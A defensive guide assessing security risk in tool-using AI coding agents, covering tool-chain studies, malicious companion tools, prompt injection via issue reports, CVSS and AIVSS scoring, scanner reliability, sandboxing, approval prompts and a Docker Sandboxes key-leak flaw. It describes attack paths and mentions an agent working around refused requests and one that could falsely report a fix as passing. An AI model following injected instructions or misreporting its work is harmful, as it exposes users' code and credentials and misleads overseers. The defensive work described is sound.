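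*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) searched for chains of tools in 20 popular open-source agents with 998 tools between them. It first found 199 tools in which an argument could reach a dangerous operation, such as running a command. It then worked backwards to the tools that could supply that argument, either directly or through something like a shared file. A language model discarded the chains that made no sense as a task.

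This left 2,388 chains, about 119 per agent. The average agent had 50 tools, which can be ordered in about 3 × 10^64 ways. The researchers checked 200 of the chains by hand and found every link correct in 183.

Wu and colleagues went on to confirm 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 agents, and 302 of these needed more than one tool. They triggered 140 of the 365 through outside content such as web pages, and these are the more relevant ones for an agent like the maintenance agent. The other 225 needed a malicious user to instruct the agent, which is a serious concern for a public chatbot but a small one for an agent that only its owner can instruct.

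### A malicious tool among honest ones

In those studies, outsiders misused tools that worked as their developers intended. Li, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Les Dissonances*, tested what happens when one of an agent's tools is itself malicious. They started with 281 tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular kits for building agents, and could set up and run 66 of them.

For each of the 66 tools, a language model wrote a malicious companion tool described as helping the real one, for instance by preparing its input. The researchers gave an agent both tools and five tasks that needed the real one. They did this with a companion designed to run before the real tool, and again with one designed to run after it. An attack counted as a success if it worked in at least one of five rounds.

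| What the companion achieved | Real tools affected, of 66 |
|---|---|
| The agent called it just before or after the real tool | 50 |
| It collected data connected with the real tool's work | 48 |
| It changed what the real tool received or returned | 45 |

One success in five rounds is a lenient threshold, but many of the attacks were reliable. When the companion was designed to run first, the agent called it in all five rounds for at least half of the vulnerable tools.

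Li and colleagues also tried four existing defences on ten of the tools, and none clearly stopped the attacks. The most effective one removed tools that seemed unnecessary for the task. It sometimes removed the real tool too, and the researchers could get around it by calling the companion necessary in its description.

The test used GPT-4o, an older model, and began with the malicious tool already installed, although getting it installed is a large part of an attacker's work. But the companion tools didn't need to include suspicious instructions to the model. One offered to convert company names into stock symbols, and the agent tended to use it even though the model could supply the symbols without it.

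### What the graph misses

A companion like that could easily get the wrong label. Its description suggests a simple lookup, which would get none of the five labels, but its code sends the user's request to a stranger's server. Li and colleagues also showed that a tool can load its description from a remote server when it starts, so the model may see different text from what a reviewer approved. Reading the code helps only if it is available. For a remote server, the assessor should assume that the operator can keep or pass on everything the agent sends.

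Labels can also be wrong for tools that aren't designed to deceive. Zhao and colleagues' language model found 98% of the tools that their reviewers considered dangerous, but about one in seven of the labels it assigned was wrong. Missing labels are the more serious error because they hide possible attack paths, while extra labels only take the assessor some time to check.

Failing to trigger a capability isn't a good reason to remove its label. Zhao and colleagues' first pass marked 5,666 tools as potentially risky, over five times the number they later confirmed. Some of the rest were probably false alarms. But about 30% of the servers needed accounts that the researchers couldn't easily get, and others needed complicated software or didn't run reliably.

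Even with correct labels, the graph covers only the harms the assessor looks for. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, the companion replaced the stock symbol for Netflix with the one for Nike, so the agent looked up the wrong share price. No secret leaked and no command ran, so a search based on the five labels would have missed this. For an agent that handles money or gives advice, the assessor should add wrong answers to the list of harms.

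The graph also can't predict which tool the model will choose, so some of the maintenance agent's five paths may be unlikely in practice. In Zhao and colleagues' tests with one chain, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaked nothing in 75 runs each, while DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in most of their runs.

Even 75 failures in a row would be consistent with a success rate of up to about 4%, and those runs used only three versions of the hostile text, while an attacker could try many more. The maintenance agent's host application also updates itself, so the model that refused during the test may not be the one that reads next month's issue reports. The assessor should therefore leave the path in the graph and record such results beside it as evidence of how likely it is.

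## Estimating the risk of the whole system

The maintenance agent has five dangerous paths, and the developer probably can't close them all in one afternoon. To decide which to close first, the developer needs to estimate how likely an attack along each path is to succeed and how much harm it would do. Security teams usually start with published severity scores, but those rate single flaws, and nobody publishes scores for paths through several tools.

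### What a CVSS score measures

Most teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates one vulnerability from 0 to 10. The non-profit FIRST maintains CVSS, and its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* groups the properties that affect a score. The base metrics cover the flaw itself, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network, whether the attack needs a login, and what it would expose or damage. Threat metrics record whether anybody is exploiting the flaw, and environmental metrics describe one installation. If a team leaves the threat and environmental metrics blank, the calculation assumes the worst for both.

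Most published scores are base scores. NVD leaves the environmental part of the score to its users because it can't know how each of them has installed a program. The security company Rapid7 (2023) notes that the base score measures severity and that people shouldn't rely on it alone to assess risk.

The highest score among an agent's tools can understate or overstate the risk of the whole agent. Here it would badly understate the risk, because the path from file writing to Git involves no known flaw and so has no CVSS score. In other cases it overstates the risk. A flaw rated 9.8 matters much less if the tool runs in a sandbox with no credentials and only trusted people can supply its input.

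### Adjusting a score to one installation

The environmental metrics let an operator replace the base values with ones that fit their own system. Suppose a flaw that gives anyone on the network full control of a tool, without a login, scores 9.3. If the operator puts a login in front of the tool, the score falls to 8.7. If the tool's account also holds a key to the company's cloud service, the operator can record harm to that second system, and the score rises to 9.4. The operator can find this key in the inventory, but the tool's author couldn't have known about it.

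FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) also covers chains, in which an attacker uses one flaw to reach another. The analyst scores each flaw separately, then scores the chain by how hard it is to get in through the first flaw and how much harm the last one does. For example, an attacker could combine the flaw that scores 8.7 because it needs a login with a minor flaw that lets strangers log in, as LangFlow's automatic tokens did. The chain scores 9.3, more than either flaw alone, because the attacker doesn't need a login to start.

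This advice is useful, but it assumes that every link is a vulnerability. For a path made of tools that work as intended, the assessor has to use the same method without an official score. The maintenance agent's worst path starts with an issue report that any stranger can file and ends at the cloud key, and an assessor should judge it by who can start it and what it reaches.

### OWASP's score for agents

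OWASP, a non-profit organisation best known for its lists of common software risks, is developing a scoring system for agents called AIVSS. Version 0.8 starts with a flaw's CVSS score and raises it according to how much freedom the agent has. The assessor gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors, including whether it acts without approval, how powerful its tools are, and whether it remembers things between sessions. The formula is:

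AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat) × mitigation

The threat value is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working example exists, and 0.5 if neither is known. The mitigation value ranges from 1 for weak protection to 0.67 for strong protection.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts an assistant's goal over a long conversation. The flaw has a CVSS score of only 2.1, and the agent's factors add up to 6.5. The score rises by (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5.0, to a final 7.1.

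The formula would give even a harmless flaw, with a CVSS score of 0, a score of 6.3 in the same agent. It also leaves little room to rank flaws. All ten of OWASP's worked examples end up between 7.1 and 10.0, although their CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4. The factors are hard to score consistently, too. For a flaw with a CVSS score of 5.0, an assessor who totals the factors at 4 gets 6.9 ("medium"), and one who totals them at 6 gets 7.9 ("high"). Two assessors would differ that much if they disagreed by half a point on each of four factors.

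OWASP's system scores one vulnerability at a time, so it doesn't rate a whole agent, but its ten factors make a good checklist. When the increase from those factors is much larger than the original score, OWASP sensibly advises restricting the agent instead of concentrating on the patch. It also warns against averaging scores or treating 9.7 as worse than 9.4.

### How ToFu turns descriptions into tests

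Neither score estimates how often tools have flaws. The October 2026 *ToFu* study by Ananto and colleagues took the unusual approach of judging tools against their own descriptions, and found bugs in 343 of 3,405.

A tool's schema may define an argument only as text, while the tool's description specifies that the text names a file in the workspace. The description therefore implies a rule that the tool should refuse files anywhere else. ToFu tests such rules in four steps.

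1. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, reads the tool's description and picks suitable checks from a fixed set of 74. A file path might get a check for paths that leave the workspace, and a web address a check for forbidden destinations.
2. The model writes about 11 starting inputs. A fuzzer, which is a program that tries many varied inputs, then alters them for 60 seconds while keeping them valid under the schema.
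3. ToFu looks for broken rules. In Python tools, it can record the files that the tool opens, the commands it starts and the addresses it contacts. Otherwise it relies on the tool's response, and reports a possible bug if the tool accepts a value that it should have refused.
4. The researchers reproduce the possible bugs and read the code, so that they don't report a script runner for running a script.

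The fuzzer calls each tool directly, so no agent can clean up or refuse a hostile value. The first three steps produced 508 possible bugs. The researchers rejected 103 and merged 152 duplicates, leaving 253. The number of affected tools is higher because one bug can affect several tools.

| Kind of bug | Number | What the tool did |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected output | 115 | Repeated hostile text without neutralising characters that a web page could treat as code |
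| Path traversal | 64 | Accepted a path outside the permitted folder |
| Log injection | 58 | Let its input add misleading entries to a log |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 | Fetched an address that it should have refused |
| Data exfiltration | 5 | Sent out data that it should have kept private |
| Command injection | 3 | Ran part of its input as a command |
| Leftover temporary file | 1 | Failed to delete a file it had created |

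The figure of 343 tools with verified bugs out of 3,405 probably understates how often the tools failed, because only about 1,500 of them ran. Many of the others needed a login or a service that the researchers didn't have. Roughly 23% of the tools that ran had a verified bug.

### Why a ToFu bug is not a proven attack

ToFu counts a flaw when a tool mishandles a hostile value that its description implies it should refuse or make safe. For an attack to succeed, an outsider also has to get that value to the model, the model has to pass it to the tool, and the result has to harm somebody. Reflected output and log injection make up 68% of the flaws, and many of them may be harmless in practice. Reflected output, for example, matters mainly if some program displays the tool's output as a web page.

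Ananto and colleagues also ran VIPER-MCP, which tries to trigger flaws through a live agent, on the same 273 servers. It confirmed an exploit in 11 of them, while ToFu found bugs in 118. In one server that searches for research papers, five methods, including VIPER-MCP's code analysis, found the same path flaw, but VIPER-MCP's agent failed to exploit it. In another server, the agent was supposed to send a forbidden web address but sent a harmless public one.

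A failed attempt by one agent doesn't make a bug safe, and some of the bugs did damage during testing. One server deleted files outside its workspace on the researchers' machine, and another closed terminal sessions it didn't own.

### From one server to four

An assessor can use these studies to estimate the chance that an agent with four MCP servers has at least one flawed server. If the share of flawed servers is p and the servers are independent, the chance that all four have no flaw is (1 − p)^4, so the chance that at least one is flawed is 1 − (1 − p)^4.

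ToFu found bugs in 118 of 273 servers, or 43%. At that rate, an agent that uses four servers has about a 90% chance (1 − 0.57^4) of using at least one with a bug, assuming bugs occur independently. A 2025 study by Hasan and colleagues found general vulnerabilities in only 7.2% of 1,899 servers, according to *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Another study, cited in *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), found 833 vulnerable servers among 67,057 registry entries.

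| Evidence | Share of servers with a flaw | Chance that at least one of four has one |
|---|---|---|
| ToFu, among the 273 servers it could test | 43% | 90% |
| Hasan and colleagues, 1,899 servers | 7.2% | 26% |
| VIPER-MCP on ToFu's 273 servers | 4.0% | 15% |
| Registry entries, 67,057 | 1.2% | 5% |
| VIPER-MCP on 39,884 repositories | 0.27% at most | 1% |

The last row says "at most" because VIPER-MCP found 106 flaws, and some repositories may have had more than one.

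These figures differ partly because the studies chose their servers differently. ToFu started with popular open-source projects, each with at least ten stars on GitHub. It identified 1,404 that offered tools, but many wouldn't build or run. The final 273 each had at least one tool that succeeded when given a hostile test value, so a server that rejected every such value would apparently have been left out. If all 1,404 servers were counted, and those that ToFu couldn't test had no flaws, the share would fall to 8.4% and the chance for four servers would fall from 90% to 30%. These lower figures are probably too low, but they show how much the result depends on the choice of sample.

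At the other extreme, large collections include many projects that hardly anyone uses. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found that more than half of the entries in six marketplaces were placeholders, abandoned projects or otherwise of little value. A half-finished server with one simple tool has fewer places for a flaw, and no one can confirm an exploit against a server that doesn't start.

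The studies also define flaws differently and test to different depths. Hasan and colleagues used scanners that examined code without running it. VIPER-MCP counts only three kinds of flaw, and only if an agent triggers them. Its large scan also left out flaws that were already public. ToFu counts many more kinds of flaw and needs no agent, but testing each tool for 60 seconds missed some bugs. Of the 253 bugs, 22 appeared only when Ananto and colleagues tested 34 servers for 24 hours each.

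VIPER-MCP's results on ToFu's servers help separate these causes. On the same 273 servers, ToFu's figure is about 11 times as high as VIPER-MCP's, and this difference must come from what the two papers count and how they test. VIPER-MCP's figure is about 15 times as high on those servers as in its large scan, probably mostly because of the choice of servers. The comparison is rough because two different teams ran VIPER-MCP.

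The most useful figure depends on what the assessor wants to know. For servers like ToFu's, 90% is a reasonable warning that at least one tool doesn't do what its description promises. For flaws that somebody has already exploited through an agent, 15% is a closer estimate. None of the percentages estimates the chance of an attack this year, which also depends on whether anybody tries.

### Whether the servers are independent

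The formula assumes that flaws in different servers are independent, which is unlikely because many servers share the same libraries. Guo and colleagues found that Java servers overwhelmingly rely on Spring, a popular set of libraries, so one flaw in Spring could affect many of them. The same person also tends to choose all of an agent's servers, and someone who chose one carelessly may have chosen the others carelessly too.

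If flaws tend to occur together, the chance of having at least one is lower than the formula suggests. In the extreme case, where either all four servers are flawed or none are, ToFu's figure gives a 43% chance instead of 90%. But each of the systems in that 43% would have four flawed servers to repair.

The formula also treats all servers as equally risky. A file writer has more ways to go wrong than a calculator, so an average over all kinds of server may underestimate the risk for a coding agent. The formula also counts only flaws in individual servers, so it leaves out the path from file writing to Git, which doesn't require a flaw in any single server.

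### How much scanners disagree

An assessor could scan the four servers instead of using these averages, but the result depends heavily on the scanner. Ananto and colleagues compared ToFu with five other methods on the same 273 servers.

| Method | What it looks for | Servers flagged | Also flagged by ToFu |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToFu | Tools that break rules implied by their descriptions | 118 | |
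| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anything that the model considers unsafe in a tool | 119 | 71 |
| CodeQL | Known patterns of unsafe code | 95 | 56 |
| ToolFuzz | Tools that fail or give wrong answers when an agent uses them | 92 | 56 |
| VIPER-MCP's code analysis | Paths from an argument to a dangerous operation | 48 | 36 |
| Cisco's MCP Scanner | Suspicious descriptions, and code that doesn't match them | 46 | 23 |

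ToFu and Claude Sonnet 5 flagged almost the same number of servers, but had only 71 in common. At least one method flagged 206 of the 273 servers. Some disagreement is to be expected because the methods measure different things. For example, CodeQL raised 59 alerts on a server for Google's office programs, while ToFu raised none. Many of CodeQL's alerts concerned things like what the server writes to its logs, and ToFu could run only one tool successfully because it had no Google account.

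The largest comparison, *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026), supports the same caution. The researchers collected 64,611 different servers in a dataset called MCPZoo and could run more than 37,000 of them. Existing scanners called 96.89% of servers risky, but when the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct. Different scanners also gave inconsistent results. Putting 96.89% into the formula for four servers would give a chance of more than 99.999% that at least one is risky, which looks exact but would be based mostly on false alarms.

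Scanners do worst on some of the flaws that matter most to an assessor. In *Same Name, Different Server*, 56% of a pattern-based scanner's findings were correct overall, but only 17% to 24% were correct for flaws that depend on what happens to a value later, such as whether it reaches a shell.

Scanners also miss problems. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) tested two scanners on 120 deliberately malicious servers, and one, mcp-scan, detected four. *After the Party* (2026) examined three scanners that check skills for OpenClaw. The scanners disagreed on 38% of the skills that all three had checked. An estimated 24% of the skills that none of them flagged should have been flagged.

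Requiring several scanners to agree would therefore be a poor rule. In *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), which also studied scanners of OpenClaw skills, 82% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner. An assessor should read the code behind each alert and record a clean scan as "this scanner found nothing" instead of "no flaws".

### Ranking the maintenance agent's paths

Once an agent's inventory is complete, the assessor can judge the actual paths instead of using an average. Three scores, each from 1 to 3, are enough for this.

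- Reach is who can start the path. Any stranger is 3, someone who already has a place in the project is 2, and someone who must first break into something else is 1.
- Likelihood is how often the remaining steps would work. A path that would usually work is 3, one that has worked in tests of similar agents but unreliably is 2, and one that also needs unusual luck is 1.
- Damage is the worst result. Running commands under the developer's account is 3, leaking private code is 2, and a nuisance that the developer can undo is 1.

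The assessor multiplies the scores to sort the paths. The table includes the five paths from the capability graph and the possibility that somebody tampers with a library one of the servers uses.

| Rank | Path | Reach | Likelihood | Damage | Product | Least certain judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1= | File writing, then Git: a command in Git's settings runs | 3 | 2 | 3 | 18 | Whether the model would write the settings |
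| 1= | File writing, then the developer: the developer runs harmful code or settings | 3 | 2 | 3 | 18 | Whether the developer would notice |
| 3 | Git, used twice: private code appears in the public project | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 | How much the private code matters |
| 4 | Git, then the developer: the developer runs a stranger's version | 3 | 1 | 3 | 9 | Whether the developer would notice |
| 5 | Git, then message sending: private code appears in the shared channel | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | Whether anyone there would misuse it |
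| 6 | A tampered library runs inside a server | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | How well the lock files protect the servers |

The reach scores come mostly from the inventory. Anyone can file an issue report, but only the team and its outside contributors can read the shared channel. The damage scores depend partly on facts, such as the developer's account being able to read the cloud key, and partly on the owner's judgement. For example, leaking the private project might deserve a 3 if it were the company's main product.

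The assessor has to score likelihood almost entirely by judgement. Even against the models that never leaked data in Zhao and colleagues' tests, the attack's success rate could be as high as about 4% per attempt. At that rate, a stranger who filed 50 different reports would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, again assuming independent attempts. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance would be about 5%. The test results are consistent with both rates, so a likelihood score of 2 is a reasonable compromise until the assessor has tested this agent.

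The assessor should also check whether the ranking holds when scores change slightly. Raising one score by a point in any of the lower four rows can bring that path level with the top two, but never above them. The ranking is more sensitive to whether the developer would notice a stranger's version of the project, since changing that likelihood from 1 to 2 moves the path from fourth to joint first. The developer can easily test this by asking a colleague to switch the folder's version unannounced.

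### Whether the numbers are worth having

There is a good case against all of this arithmetic, because multiplying rough inputs produces a number that looks more precise than they are. Nothing shows that a threat rated 2 for likelihood is twice as likely as one rated 1. Huang and colleagues score 57 threats to MCP systems on five criteria and give the worst, hostile instructions in a tool's description, 46.5 out of 50, though it's hard to see what evidence could justify the half point.

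Numbers can also mislead decision-makers. A manager who wants to approve an agent with four servers could cite the 1% figure, and one who wants to block it could cite the 90% figure, both from real research. Attacks also don't occur at random. A flaw that nobody knows about may go unused for years, and then attackers may try it everywhere within days of its publication.

The main reply is that the assessor has to decide what to fix first anyway, and that decision relies on an estimate whether or not it is written down. Written scores let a colleague object to a particular one, such as the guess about what the developer would notice, and the check on small changes to the scores shows which objections would affect the order. This justifies using the numbers to order the work, but not declaring an agent safe because its total is low.

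An assessor who still distrusts multiplication can use a few yes-or-no questions instead. OWASP is working with partners on decision trees of this kind to use alongside its scores. For the maintenance agent, it would be enough to ask whether any stranger can start the path and whether it ends with commands running under the developer's account. If both answers are yes, the developer closes the path before running the agent again. Under this rule, the developer would close the top two paths in the table and the one in which the developer runs a stranger's version of the project, which ranked fourth only because the assessor guessed that the developer would notice.

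## Reducing the risk and testing again

The maintenance agent still has all five dangerous paths. The table ranks six remedies by how little each leaves to go wrong afterwards, and shows how each affects four problems from the assessment. Removing a tool ranks above adding an approval prompt because a tool the agent doesn't have can't fail, while a prompt helps only if somebody makes the right decision each time it appears.

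| Remedy | Command injection in a tool | Tool open to the network | Tampered library | Dangerous combination of tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Take the tool away | Removes it | Removes it | Removes it | Removes it, if the tool takes part |
| 2. Repair the code | Removes it | Removes it, if the repair adds a login | No effect | Rarely any effect |
| 3. Narrow the account and credentials | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
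| 4. Isolate the tool in a sandbox | Limits the damage | Can block outside callers | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
| 5. Restrict where it can send data | Can keep stolen data in | Little effect | Can keep stolen data in | Can stop a leak |
| 6. Ask a person to approve | Helps if the person spots the odd value | No effect, because the caller skips the agent | No effect | Helps if the person sees what the steps add up to |

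### Taking a tool away, or giving it less

Most agents receive every tool that their connected servers offer, for the whole session, according to *PRISM* (2026). A tool added for one afternoon's work therefore stays available to the model. Removing a tool removes its undiscovered flaws as well as its known ones. The assessor should check that no remaining tool can do the same thing, since an agent with a general command tool can run Git whether or not it has a Git tool. Once a tool is removed, a person has to do its work or manage without it.

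Repairing the code lets the agent keep a tool it needs, as when the developer removed the shell from the code search tool. But each repair fixes only one flaw, and the operator has to notice the new version, which may come out without a CVE. Repairs also can't help with a tool that is dangerous because of what it is for.

The operator can then reduce what the tool can access. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper set out the principle of least privilege, that a program should have only the access its job needs. Under this principle, a local server should run under a separate account that can open the project folder but not the developer's other files, and a credential should work for one purpose and expire.

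An experiment with decoy keys shows how much narrow credentials can help. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) describes how two researchers at Stony Brook University published 300 container images with keys hidden inside. Bots emptied the accounts behind the unrestricted OpenAI and Anthropic keys. In the second round, some keys had restricted permissions, and nobody used those to run a model. Bots first used the Amazon cloud keys a median of 51 seconds after publication, so cancelling a leaked key after noticing the leak would usually be too late. The bots' operators mostly wanted something to spend or resell, but an attacker seeking private code might still use a restricted key that could read it.

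Limiting which tools an agent can use is often too crude. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a landlord's notice and raises the user's rent payment. Hidden text in the notice asks the agent to redirect a different payment to a stranger. Both calls use the same tool, so a list of permitted tools can't allow one and block the other. The limit has to apply to the arguments of each call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds limits on how much data a tool returns and what an agent may pass to a subagent.

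Ajar measures how much unneeded access a defence leaves open. It presents the defence with calls that a task doesn't need and weights each one by harm, from 1 for a reversible read to 27 for an irreversible payment. The leakage score is the total weight of the calls the defence allows, divided by the total weight of all the unneeded calls. Suppose there are ten reversible reads and one irreversible payment. A defence that allows only the reads scores 10/37, or 27%. A defence that allows only the payment scores 27/37, or 73%, even though it blocks ten of the eleven calls.

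Sharma and colleagues tested five defences on 97 ordinary tasks. Two had almost identical leakage, but agents completed 37 percentage points more tasks with the slightly tighter one. A tight limit therefore doesn't have to make agents much less useful, and an operator choosing between products should ask for both leakage and task completion figures. The scores also shifted when the researchers repeated the same questions, so a small difference between two products means little.

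### Sandboxes and outgoing connections

A sandbox for an MCP server is usually a container or a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends making files read-only except in named folders, allowing connections only to listed network addresses, limiting memory and computing power, and keeping the host's credentials and environment variables out of the sandbox. With these settings, an attacker who exploited the old code search tool could have run commands in a sandbox that held a copy of a public project, but would not have had access to a cloud key.

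Software can do much of the work of writing such limits. In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025) built a system that reads a server's source code and generates a manifest, a list of the files, network access and secrets that the server needs. They sent 96 manifests to the servers' developers, and the replies indicated that 80.9% were correct as generated. The rest needed changes, so a person should still read each one. Enforcing the limits added 0.6 milliseconds on average. A server can still misuse the access it keeps, as with any sandbox.

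The sandbox also has to cover the right programs. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands, so MCP servers and hooks still run directly on the user's machine. Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime, which is still in beta, can enclose the whole application. Unless the user allows it, nothing inside the runtime can change the project's Git settings, and this restriction would block the maintenance agent's path from file writing to Git. On Linux, the runtime sets which files to protect when it starts, so the restriction doesn't cover a repository that the agent creates later.

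A sandbox can also fail to start without anyone noticing. GitLab uses the same runtime for agents on its platform. If the runtime can't create a sandbox, the job runs without one and logs a warning. Since version 19.6, administrators can make such jobs fail instead.

The main drawback of sandboxing is upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "safe but high-maintenance" because somebody has to configure each new capability.

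An agent in a sandbox without network limits can still leak every file it can read, which is why Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues for restricting both files and connections. Bühler and colleagues describe a malicious server that supposedly looks up places on Google Maps, but its code connects to another address instead of Google's. A list of permitted addresses would block that connection.

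Such a list doesn't stop data from leaving through a permitted service that strangers also use, such as a public code-hosting site. It may also leave name lookups unrestricted. Before a program connects to a site, the computer asks for the site's numerical address, and that request can reach whoever runs the domain, so data can leave inside the requested name. The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026) reports that an Amazon service for running agents' code allowed these lookups in a mode that was supposed to have no network access. Amazon called this intended and told customers who needed complete isolation to use another mode. The operator should apply the list to lookups as well as connections.

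### Asking a person to approve

Requiring approval doesn't remove any of the agent's abilities. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one practitioner described refusing several requests, after which the agent continued another way. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still within the limit.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has the best measurement of how well people use approval prompts. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

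Auto mode replaces most prompts with a classifier, a program that judges whether each action is risky. The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have stopped 943 (89.6%).

Anthropic used these results to justify a product change, and developers might be more careful on their own machines than the testers, who had nothing of their own at risk. Even so, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review played a part in 105 of 290 reported incidents. In 80 of them, users had allowed actions to run without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

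Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but people seem to read a plan more carefully than a command that follows dozens of others. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that the most common approval prompts show the least information, often just a raw command on one line. Approval works best if the agent asks rarely, and when the person can see the whole result, such as a finished fix.

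Classifiers can be wrong too. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode, it still missed 7% of a set of attacks designed to defeat it. In July 2026 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, showed that attackers could get automatic approval in two coding agents to run harmful code. Approval should never be the only safeguard.

### When the isolation held and the keys could still leak

Protective software can have flaws too, so it belongs in the inventory. Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents inside virtual machines and keeps the developer's keys outside them. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, the agent sends its requests with a placeholder, and a proxy on the developer's computer swaps in the real key. A kit, a packaged agent configuration that may come from a third party, lists the addresses that should receive the key. Since version 0.43.0, the developer has had to approve those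 addresses.

On November 30, 2026, Peyton Kennedy disclosed in Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* that a kit could get around this approval. The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) gives the details.

1. The developer approves a kit that sends the Anthropic key only to Anthropic. Docker Sandboxes records the service and the address.
2. Whoever controls the kit publishes a new version that lists a different address.
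3. The developer creates a sandbox with the new version. The software finds an approval for the Anthropic service and doesn't ask again.
4. The proxy sends the real key to the new address.

The software saved the approved addresses but never compared them with the ones in the kit. The agent never held the key or left its virtual machine, so a test of the isolation would have found nothing wrong. Kennedy demonstrated the flaw with a dummy key and a test server, and nobody had reported real attacks by December 1. Docker fixed it on November 30 in version 0.55.0, which enforces the approved addresses, according to PCQuest.

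The log recorded the connection as allowed but didn't show that a key was sent with it. Developers who ran third-party kits on an affected version therefore can't rule out a leak by reading the log, and should replace the keys that those kits could use. Docker makes stored keys available to every sandbox by default, but developers can limit future damage by restricting a key to one sandbox. Kits in an older format need no approval for the keys they request, so the assessor should check the format of each kit.

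Kennedy scores the flaw 6.9 on the current version of CVSS and Docker scores it 5.6, because they disagree about whether the base score should include harm to the account behind the stolen key. An operator should include that harm, since the attacker wants the account.

Docker Sandboxes had two other relevant flaws in 2026. In June, CIRCL's *CVE-2026-12039 (GCVE-0-2026-12039)* (2026) recorded that the product's list of permitted addresses didn't apply to name lookups. In August, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026) recorded that a folder attached as read-only could still be written to from inside the sandbox. A sandbox is still worth using, because an agent running directly on the laptop could read the keys without exploiting any flaw. But the product changes quickly. It had five releases in four weeks, counting version 0.55.0 and the four November releases that Docker (2026) lists, and any of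 them could have changed a result that an assessor relied on.

### Who is responsible

Three parties can reduce an agent's risk, and each controls something that the others don't.

| Party | What it controls | What it usually can't know |
|---|---|---|
| Tool author | The tool's code, default settings, libraries and release notes | Which other tools the agent has, and who writes the text it reads |
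| Host application vendor | What approval prompts show, how the application starts and updates servers, and what its sandbox covers | Which credentials are within the agent's reach |
| Operator | Which tools the agent has, its accounts, keys, network access and versions | Flaws in code that the operator can't read |

The operator has the hardest job because only the operator can see the whole combination of agent and tools. Suppliers also sometimes decline to change a behaviour, as Amazon did with name lookups. Even if the operator disagrees, they should then treat the behaviour as permanent and either work around it or stop using the product. When a supplier accepts the blame and releases a fix, as Docker did, the operator still has to install it and replace any exposed keys.

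### Three changes to the maintenance agent

The developer chooses remedies from different parts of the ranking.

1. The developer removes the Git server, and from now on commits and publishes fixes by hand.
2. The host application and the other three servers move into a virtual machine with its own account. It holds a copy of the public project, a key for the model provider with a monthly spending limit, and a chat token that can only post to one private team channel. It can contact only the model provider, the issue tracker and the chat service, and can look up only their names.
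3. The developer reads each fix as a list of changed lines, copies only those files into the real project, and first runs them in a temporary container with no credentials.

The virtual machine gets a copy of the project folder because sharing the real one would let the agent leave Git settings there for the developer to trigger. The assessor then recounts the paths, using the same scores for reach, likelihood and damage as before.

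| Path | Before | After | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| File writing, then Git | 18 | Closed | The agent can't run Git |
| File writing, then the developer | 18 | 9 | The developer would have to miss harmful code in the review and the trial run |
| Git, used twice | 12 | Closed | The agent can't read private projects |
| Git, then the developer | 9 | Closed | The agent can't switch versions |
| Git, then message sending | 8 | Closed | The agent has no private code to post |
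| A tampered library runs inside a server | 3 | 1 | It would find only a limited key and a limited token |
| A stranger's report leads the agent to post a misleading message | Not listed | 6 | The earlier labels covered leaks and commands, but not deceiving colleagues |

Four of the five paths are closed. The problem in the last row was there all along, but the assessor noticed it only while deciding what the chat token should allow. It makes the remaining path worse, because the agent could post that a harmful fix had passed every test. The developer should therefore ignore the agent's summary when reviewing a fix.

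The score of 9 depends on the judgement that harmful code would rarely get past the developer. If the likelihood were 2 instead of 1, the path would score 18, the same as before the changes. The score could also understate the damage, since anyone who installs the project would receive the harmful code and the scale stops at 3.

### Testing the changes

A clean result after a repair means little unless the same test found the flaw beforehand. The assessor runs each placeholder test on the old version, confirms that it shows the flaw, and then repeats it on the repaired one. Someone who didn't write the repair should also try variations of the tests.

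Anthropic tested auto mode in this way with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo supplied attacks that had worked, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed. It also missed about 2% of those it had previously caught, so old tests are worth repeating after every fix.

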